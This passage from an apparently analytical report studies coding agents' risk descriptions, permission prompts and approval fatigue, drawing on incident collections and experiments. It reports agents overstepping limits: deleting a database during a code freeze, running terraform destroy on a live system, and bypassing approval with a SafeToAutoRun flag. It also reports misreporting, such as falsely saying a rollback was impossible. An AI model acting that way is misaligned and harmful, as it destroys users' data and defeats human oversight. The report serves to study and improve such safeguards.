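Confidence fell during the work and was higher again once there was a complete solution to look at. It fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning. The final estimates also hardly separated successes from failures. Given one of each at random, they would have ranked the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time. Estimates made before any code was written did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that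 a plausible-looking solution draws attention away from how hard the problem is.

They also asked the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced the share of failed attempts that it gave at least a 70% chance of success from 72% with an ordinary review to 45%. In one task, it gave a one-line fix an 85% chance after an ordinary review, but only 25% after the search for bugs revealed that a later step would drop the new field. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code, so a fixed correction to its estimates would have worked better.

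Agreement between models was a poor sign that a prediction was right. Before the work started, the three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

These percentages do not apply to permission prompts, because most attempts at these tasks fail, while most commands that agents propose do roughly what they should. Failing to repair a program is also different from causing damage. The weak link between confidence and outcome may still apply to permission prompts. If an agent sounds equally sure about good and bad steps, its confident tone doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

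### Why reversibility is hard to judge from inside a task

Whether someone can undo an action depends largely on things outside the task, such as backups. The sensor readings would have been recoverable if the colleague had kept a copy on a laptop, but an agent working in the project folder can't see that laptop. It may not be able to see the computer's own backups either, or know whether they work. Even the developer who lost his family photographs needed support staff to show him how to restore them.

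Whether an action can be reversed also changes with time. An agent that overwrites a shared document can restore the old version a minute later without loss, but if three people have edited the document by the next morning, restoring the old version destroys their work. Access rights matter too, because an account that can delete a customer's record may have no right to create one with the same number and history. Information can't be taken back once someone else has read it, and Shang and colleagues count publishing confidential information as irreversible even if the agent later deletes the post.

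*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose instructions change while they work, distinguishes between reversing an agent's beliefs and reversing its changes to the outside world. It treats beliefs as always reversible, because software can cut the latest text out of the agent's working context, but outside changes as only partly reversible, depending on the action. For example, removing an agent's mistaken belief about a folder does not restore the folder if the agent has already deleted it.

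In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a program instead of the model to judge whether an action can be reversed. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. Before a call runs, the program checks those conditions against the current database and looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the whole score to zero. Kang and colleagues stress that such a sequence is a hypothesis and doesn't prove that recovery would work. Their check raised average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and it often lowered them for the stronger models. They measured how well agents completed tasks but not how often the program judged reversibility correctly.

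Better reasoning can't make up for missing information, and Zhao and colleagues prove a simple bound that makes this exact. Imagine two situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a second reservation exists. Let *p*₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything in one situation, and *p*₂ the same probability in the other. If everything the agent is allowed to look up gives the same results in both, with the same probabilities, then

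*p*₁ = *p*₂.

If the results differ somewhat, then

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two records of what the agent sees and does. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of possible records.

The same reasoning applies when the agent can't check whether a backup exists. However capable the model is, it will delete the folder without asking just as often when there is no backup as when there is one. A more cautious prompt would make it ask more often, but equally so in both situations. To tell them apart, the agent must either use a tool that shows whether a backup exists or ask someone who knows. The agent could, however, have found the readings inside `build_cache` by listing the folder's contents.

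Agents don't reliably become more careful even when they can tell that an action will change something. In *AgentAbstain*, models correctly declined 58.5% of the flawed tasks that called for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of those that called only for a report. *AURA-Eval* includes 112 items edited to make the harm harder to undo, for instance by replacing a recoverable deletion with a permanent one. The average unsafe rate for these edits was no higher than the 57% for edits to scale. The paper compares behavior before and after editing only for scale and oversight. The reversibility items also include the loss of reversibility in the text the model reads, so they test how an agent responds to that information, which is easier than discovering it.

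An undo function can also make agents more willing to act without making them more open about problems. Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier models that their action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve models acted even though the search had counted a second match, and 11 of them mentioned the problem to the user in at most half of those runs. Users who don't know about a problem are unlikely to use the undo function.

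### The accuracy of real risk statements

A search found no studies that measure how accurately agents describe risk in real permission prompts. Such a study would need the text that people saw, the command that ran and a record of the command's effects. It could then report how often harmful actions came with reassuring descriptions and how often harmless ones came with warnings. Both rates are needed because an agent that called every action dangerous would never miss a harmful one, but its warnings would be useless to the person deciding whether to approve the action.

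The existing experiments don't measure the share of harmful requests that reach a person without a warning, which is needed to estimate how much harm gets past approval. *AURA-Eval* grades reasoning that the model writes before it acts, but a model might name a risk there and leave it out of a one-line description. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of whether code works, not of what it might destroy. *AgentAbstain* grades text addressed to the user, but that text arrives after the action is over. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies the people giving approval, measuring which requests they approve under different prompt designs.

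Companies that run agents could measure how well the agents judge the risk and reversibility of their actions. Anthropic's sample logging script already stores each shell command next to the model's description of it, so companies would only need to add a record of what the command changed.

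## Incidents in which people relied on an agent's mistaken account

Until companies publish such measurements, the main evidence about approvals that went wrong comes from users' own reports of accidents. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports in what they call the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. The study shows which failures users complain about and how often their own review played a part. A few longer accounts also include what the agent told the user before the damage.

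### The 290 reports and their causes

Most of the reports (205) are issues on GitHub, where users tell a program's developers about faults. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code appears in 97 reports, Codex in 61, Cursor in 37, Gemini in 32 and Copilot in 28, and eight other products account for the remaining 35. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

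Of the 290 reports, 158 confirm that harm occurred, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing any damage. The researchers read 100 reports and defined a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then applied the labels to all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output.

| Where the failure lay | Reports | Causes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
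| Harness | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative approval requests (31) |

The counts overlap because one report can have several causes. In the 80 reports with automatic approval, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. No prompt appeared, so a description in one could not have misled them. The 31 reports of uninformative requests are more relevant to mistaken descriptions, but they cover any prompt that left the action's effect unclear. The classification has no category for a false description, so it doesn't show how often people approved something harmful because they believed the agent.

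The 130 wrong actions fall into three overlapping kinds. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted archived. In 50 it did more than the user asked, as when a user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. A user has a fair chance of catching a wrong goal at the approval prompt, because an agent that means to delete files will probably say so. Incorrect tool use is harder to catch, because the agent will probably describe what it meant the command to do.

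Among the reports that involved harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% concerned files that the agent overwrote or otherwise changed, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. The agent recognised the harm and apologised in 21% of the reports that recorded its reaction. In another 68% it carried on, and the user had to discover the damage some other way. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known, but this figure is probably too high for agent use in general, because people don't report damage they haven't noticed.

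### Why reading the command may not be enough

A careful user might ignore the agent's description and read the command, but this can require reading a script or working through code, as with the prompts for `setup.py` and `sed -i`. Zhong and colleagues also collected reports of commands whose effect depended on something outside the visible text.

One Codex user complained that the approval prompt showed only the part of a command before `&&`, which joins two commands so that the second runs if the first succeeds. A user could therefore approve a harmless command without seeing the harmful one that followed it.

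In another report, Claude Code ran `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder, in the main project folder instead of the intended subfolder for build output. After the user interrupted the session, the shell was no longer in that subfolder. The command looks the same in either folder, so anyone reading it would have needed to know which folder the shell was in to tell what it would delete.

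A third agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On Mac and Linux, the shell treats that character as the user's home folder unless it is quoted or escaped. The agent did neither, so the command deleted the home folder. "Delete the stray file named ~" would have been an honest description of the command, and many readers would have thought the command matched it.

Sometimes the danger is visible but easy to miss. Willison (2025) quotes a command that deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but the fourth, `~/`, is the user's home folder. The quoted passage doesn't show whether anyone approved the command, but someone who read the whole line and knew what `~/` meant could have stopped it. In one of the 290 reports, a user asked Copilot to move a file and Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, but the user read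 the permission prompt and prevented the deletion.

### The course platform

Few public accounts include both the agent's explanation and the person's response to it. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning, wrote one that does. In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the system his students used to submit their work.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) writes that he managed the system with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a "state file", and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything on the list. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev was adding a second website to the same set-up, against Claude's advice to keep the two separate. He had also changed laptops and left the state file on the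 old one. Without this file, Terraform began to create the whole system again. He stopped it partway and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. It then ran into difficulty and said it would use `terraform destroy`. The agent's explanation was that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them with Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler" than using Amazon's command-line tool.

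Grigorev found the argument logical and let the command run. He saw no permission prompt because he was using a mode that skips them, as he explained in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. His two accounts differ slightly on how far he agreed. In the post he says he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he recalls thinking that the proposal made sense and they should go ahead. In both accounts he relied on the agent's explanation, but he describes no formal approval.

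The explanation was wrong about the scope of the command. During the cleanup, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it so that the agent could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice, and when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, the command removed the platform.

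Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but it wouldn't have caused the loss of the platform by itself. Until the agent replaced the state file, the list contained only resources that Terraform had just created, so the same command would presumably have removed only those.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one of its tables contained 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's system had deleted the automatic backups along with the database, which Grigorev had not expected. He upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, which added about 10% to his bill. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

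Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live system's state file into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`. Because he delegated the work, he lost track of a step he would otherwise have recognised as important. He had also told the agent to leave the live system alone and to show him a list before it deleted anything. But a list of duplicates would not have described what `terraform destroy` would do, because that command works from the state file. Grigorev now has Terraform produce a plan of its changes, reads the plan and runs the commands himself.

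### The family photographs

Nick Davidov's loss of his family photographs is a less clear case. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, Claude Cowork was tidying his wife's desktop when it asked to delete what it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files". Davidov agreed. Office programs do leave temporary files behind, so the request would have looked routine.

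The agent then deleted the photographs, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. It used a terminal command, so the files did not go to the trash. Neither Apple's Time Machine backup program nor standard disk recovery brought them back. The user recovered them through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

It is unclear whether the deletion Davidov approved caused the loss of the photographs. According to NDTV's summary, the agent deleted them instead of the temporary files. But in the post NDTV quotes, Davidov says the agent was trying to rename something. In a message Landymore quotes from a screenshot, the agent wrote that the mistake happened while it was reorganising the photographs.

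If the folder was deleted in a separate step, the request about Office files may have been accurate, and Davidov may never have seen a request for the command that deleted the folder. In that case, he trusted the agent with the folder, but no false description led him to approve its deletion. If the deletion he approved included the photographs, the agent's description of what it would delete was false. The public accounts don't include the full prompt or the script. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the whole event as an allegation.

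### Reports with half the evidence

Zhong and colleagues list three shorter cases, each with an incomplete record. In one, Claude Code assured a user that two git commands were safe, but they destroyed hours of work. Git is the standard program for keeping earlier versions of code, and one of the commands, `git reset --hard`, discards changes not yet saved to that history. Claude Code's description was clearly mistaken, but the entry doesn't show whether the user approved the commands.

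In the other two entries, users gave approval without an explanation from the agent. A user working with Claude repeatedly approved commands that deleted configuration files and later admitted not reading the prompts. Another chose "allow always" in Gemini CLI while installing software, and the agent then deleted the contents of the user's documents, downloads and desktop folders. There is no evidence that either user believed a false statement by the agent.

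### When the false account came after the damage

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent to build software for his business. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything, and he had not been persuaded to approve the deletion.

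According to Briefly's *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data*, Lemkin said the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. It is hard to know whether the agent was sincerely mistaken, since Lemkin also accused it of inventing data and reports to hide its errors.

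Summer Yue's case is different because OpenClaw began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, so the accuracy of a description was not a factor.

Two reports about Antigravity, Google's coding software, suggest that an agent's mistaken belief that a command is safe can also prevent the approval prompt from appearing. In one, a user posted an exchange with the agent on Google's developer forum under the title *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*. The agent had discarded the user's unsaved work with a git command. When asked about it, the agent replied that it had wrongly assumed the command was safe and had attached a flag named `SafeToAutoRun`, which bypassed the request for approval. Zhong and colleagues list the other report, in which the same flag bypassed approval and the agent erased an entire drive.

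### Four kinds of mistaken account

An agent may be wrong about what it is acting on, how far the action reaches, whether an earlier step worked, or whether somebody can undo the result. Davidov's agent appears to have had the wrong target, since it treated a folder full of photographs as empty. Grigorev's agent had roughly the right target, a set of unwanted resources, but used a command that covered much more.

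An agent's error about an earlier step can make a sensible command destructive. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that in July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent failed to create the new folder but continued as if it existed. In Gupta's analysis, Windows' move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last. The accounts don't show whether Gupta approved the commands or what he read before they ran, so they don't establish that he relied on a mistaken description.

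A report in the collection by Zhong and colleagues has the same structure. Claude Cowork copied a set of documents and then deleted the originals. The files it copied were iCloud placeholders, which stand in for documents stored online and contain no data, so the copies had the right names but were empty. The deletion destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents. An agent that described its next step as "delete the originals, which I have already copied" would have truthfully reported what it had done, even though the copies were worthless.

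These errors are particularly hard to catch at a permission prompt because the prompt is about the current command, and the evidence of the error is in the result of an earlier one. The user would have to remember that result or go back and check it.

Lemkin's agent was too pessimistic about recovery. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes the opposite problem. The developer had told Claude to rewrite his project's git history. A backup branch, a second line of history meant to preserve the old version, existed before the work began, but the rewriting tool changed every branch, including the backup. Only 7 of about 32 saved versions remained, and he had never uploaded the code to GitHub. He attributes the loss partly to his own errors, and he later recovered the code. He had not approved the individual step, but the case shows how a backup that exists when an agent starts a command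 can be gone by the time the command finishes.

| Error | Example | What was true | What would have revealed it beforehand | Did the person rely on the agent's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Davidov's photographs | The folder was full | A list of the folder's contents | He approved a deletion, but perhaps a different one |
| Wrong scope | Grigorev's course platform | The state file listed the live system | Terraform's list of resources to remove | Yes, although no prompt appeared |
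| Wrong belief about an earlier step | Gupta's files | The new folder did not exist | A check that the folder existed | Not shown |
| Wrong belief about recovery | Lemkin's database | The rollback worked | An attempt at the rollback | No, he tried it himself |

The categories can overlap. Grigorev's agent was wrong about the scope because the state file had been replaced in an earlier step. Grigorev was wrong about recovery because he assumed that the nightly backups would remain after the database was deleted. A correct description of the command that named the database would have stopped him, but a vague warning that deletion was risky might not have, because he believed he had backups.

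### What public reports can't establish

Claude Code appears in more than three times as many of the 290 reports as Copilot, but researchers can't conclude that it caused more accidents per user without knowing how many people used each product and for how long. They also can't use the reports to calculate the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve. That calculation must include the harmful requests people refused, which users have little reason to report. The Copilot user whose prompt prevented a deletion is an exception.

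Users can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly erasing his unsaved work, then discovered that a tool he had built was resetting the folder.

The agents' apologies are weak evidence of what went wrong. After losing Gupta's files, Gemini CLI told him that the command to create a folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had sent the files to "an unknown location". Gupta found instead that the files had overwritten one another. Commenters on his post, in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent why it did something. One argued that an agent can't examine its own reasons and will only produce the kind of answer a person might give. Another replied that the agent can still read the session record, often faster than the user can, and may find a command that failed.

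Both points are reasonable, and they apply to different parts of an apology. A user can check the log to see whether an agent ran the command it says it ran, but can't check what the agent believed or intended in the same way. In Davidov's case, the folder was certainly not empty. It is plausible that the agent thought it was, but the only evidence is a message the agent wrote after deleting the photographs.

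Grigorev's account is better evidence because it includes the explanation the agent gave before the deletion. But he wrote the account afterwards, and he quotes the explanation differently in his post and in the interview. The agent's reason in the post is that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler, while in the interview it is that deleting the resources one at a time is boring.

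## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Grigorev had turned permission prompts off before his agent destroyed the course platform. Leaving them on protects people less than it seems to, because many approve actions without reading the prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue in its March 2026 account of auto mode.

People stop reading repeated prompts, or miss problems in them, for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is habituation, in which a person responds less to something because they have seen it, or something like it, many times. The second is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. The third is interruption, because each prompt takes time and concentration from the person's own work, which gives them a reason not to read it.

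### Habituation

Much of the evidence on habituation comes from older kinds of warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in the browsers Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. One common warning appears when the browser can't confirm a website's identity from its security certificate. Chrome's version showed what was wrong with the certificate, so Akhawe and Felt could compare how people responded to common faults and rarer ones.

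| Fault named in Chrome's warning | Share of certificate warnings | Share that users clicked through | About half clicked through within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Users clicked through the most common warning most often and fastest, as they would if they were habituated to it. But the certificate faults also differ in other ways. Akhawe and Felt suggest, for example, that an expired certificate may surprise people because it often appears on a site that used to work.

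People can also respond out of habit to a dialog they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently because years of accepting such agreements had made it a habit. A new user of a coding agent may therefore bring the habit from other software.

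Agent prompts also look very similar. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A deletion such as `rm -rf build_cache` therefore looks much like the harmless commands before it.

People who review agents' code show a similar change over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). As reviewers went from their least to their most experienced stage, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' pull requests did not get larger.

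The paper interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good, since its quality could have changed even if its size was stable. Reviewing code is also a longer task than answering a permission prompt. As these reviewers gained experience, their response times grew to 3.5 times as long, which the paper attributes to requests waiting in a queue.

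### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets when every image they examine is new. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with screening tasks in mind, such as finding knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In an artificial baggage-screening task, observers missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

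*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, observers find a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target and give up the search sooner when they find nothing. A user who has seen a hundred harmless commands might similarly need a more obvious danger before refusing one, and might spend less time looking for it.

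Some of the misses may be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances observers get so used to answering "absent" that they respond before they have finished looking. Someone who presses Yes out of habit may realise a moment later what the command was, but by then the agent may have run it.

The difference between habituation and the prevalence effect matters to designers. Changing a prompt's colours or layout might counter habituation, but harmful requests would be just as rare. Removing harmless prompts would reduce repetition and make harmful ones a larger share of those that remain, which should help with the prevalence effect.

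The prevalence effect has been hard to remove in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It gave observers occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for an agent's user would be practice sessions with many harmful requests, which would probably also lead the user to refuse more harmless ones.

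The fourfold increase may not apply to permission prompts, because reading a command is a different task from searching an image. Also, the target in these experiments was somewhere in the picture, whereas the prompt for `build_cache` did not mention the sensor readings.

### The cost of interruption

A person who can spot a dangerous command may still decide that reading every prompt takes too long. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another did read the requests but called it exhausting.

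A simple calculation shows when skipping a prompt makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *d* the probability that reading it reveals the harm, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, and *c* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 would destroy eight hours of work, and that reading the prompt reveals half of these harmful requests. Reading then saves an average of 14.4 seconds per request, so it is worthwhile if it takes ten seconds. If the prompt is so uninformative that reading it reveals only one harmful request in ten, the average saving falls to 2.9 seconds, which is less than the reading time, and it is reasonable to skip the prompt.

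People answering prompts don't know these quantities, and they may count only their own losses, though in the build cache case the readings belonged to a colleague. Someone who decides that prompts in general aren't worth reading will also skip the one about an action that could lose years of irreplaceable data.

Phone users have skipped permission screens too. Android used to list an app's permissions during installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether users paid attention to the list. In a laboratory experiment, 17% of participants looked at it and 42% didn't know it existed, according to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers. People who had never noticed the list can't have grown tired of reading it, although they may have been used to clicking through installation screens.

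Adding steps to an approval prompt doesn't necessarily make people read it. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass, and Akhawe and Felt found that 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. They suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that later clicks rarely change their minds. Users also rarely asked for more detail, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. A second "Are you sure?" may therefore take more of people's time without making them examine the command.

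Users of coding agents often remove the prompts instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules are broad. Some allow any command, and far more allow anything run through a program such as Python, which permits almost as much in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether.

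### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It takes the August figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If they are, a person who reads every prompt will also approve nearly all of them.

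The approval rate *A* depends on three quantities:

*A* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h* × *u*

Two reviewers can approve the same share of requests but have very different unsafe approval rates, meaning the share of harmful requests they approve. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all of these, and also 2% of the harmless ones because she would rather do the step differently. She approves about 97% of requests, and her unsafe approval rate is zero. A careless reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random approves 97% of them, harmful or not, so his unsafe approval rate is also 97%.

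The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful. Between the two accounts, some users moved to auto mode and others wrote rules that removed prompts, so different people may have been answering prompts about different commands. According to the August account, users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. But comparing plans with commands has the same weakness, because a plan may contain more to disagree with.

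Akhawe and Felt faced the same ambiguity with browser warnings, since a person who clicks through may have ignored the warning or correctly judged that the site was safe. Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, so clicking through one is nearly always a mistake. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of these warnings, which shows that people can take a warning seriously when it interrupts them.

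False alarms only partly explain why people click through certificate warnings more often. Users clicked through 70.2% of these warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt consider several explanations for the difference, including the warnings' appearance and the fact that Firefox remembered exceptions, so its users did not see the same warning repeatedly.

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it, so detecting it requires evidence of whether the user examined the request. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help pages to separate considered answers from automatic ones. A company could record the same data for permission prompts. A quick approval would be stronger evidence of rubber-stamping for a forty-line script than for `npm test`, which a user can read in a second.

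### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A more direct method is to show people a request known to be harmful and count how many approve it. For the August account, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its classifier, the model that reviews tool calls in auto mode.

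The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
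| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

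Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain this decline, but so would the prevalence effect, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, that would account for part of the difference.

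Repetition within the session can't explain most of the approvals, because testers already approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their everyday work, or failed to understand the commands. They may also have seen little reason to protect a test environment that contained nothing of theirs.

Research on browser warnings gives some support to this last explanation. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of certificate warnings in which 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In that study and a similar one, click-through rates for a Firefox warning were 55% to 80%, while a slightly revised version had a rate of 33.0% in ordinary use. In another experiment, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only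 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

Developers protecting their own code might therefore catch considerably more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous commands at a very high rate, but it doesn't establish the rate for ordinary work.

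Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and the results support that decision. The announcement leaves out how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when they affect important production systems.

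The announcement also omits what description, if any, accompanied the dangerous command. If testers saw "Run the test suite" above a command that erased a disk, some may have believed the description. The experiment therefore measures inattention and can't show how much a mistaken description adds to it. It also used commands whose danger was clear from the text, unlike `rm -rf build_cache`.

### What practitioners say decides their scrutiny

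Practitioners say they read some requests much more closely than others. Salerno and colleagues asked survey respondents what made them check a request more carefully and what made them more or less willing to grant it.

| Circumstance | Reported effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Request to write, delete or gain higher privileges | Check more carefully | 76.6% |
| Unexpected request | Check more carefully | 63.6% |
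| Work project instead of a personal one | Check more carefully | 30.8% |
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Trust in the tool or its vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Because prompts interrupt work, it is sensible to read them selectively, but even people who do so can become less attentive as the prompts grow familiar. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". Another approved many requests with little thought because of deadlines.

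Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A system that learned from a user's past answers might learn to allow whatever the user had approved when tired or in a hurry.

In this survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully, which shows the limits of self-reports. The participants also volunteered, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

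Developers who check an agent's code carefully are not necessarily as careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of all respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. The deletion of a dataset might never appear in the code, so even a thorough code review could miss it.

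Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report closer review, either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These correlations don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but they suggest that warning people about agents in general may not be enough to make them read the next prompt.

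Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

By the standards practitioners describe, the request to delete `build_cache` would have attracted some scrutiny because it was a deletion. But it also fitted the task, was limited to one folder inside the project, and came with a reassuring description from the agent.

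## How a confident description changes what a reader checks

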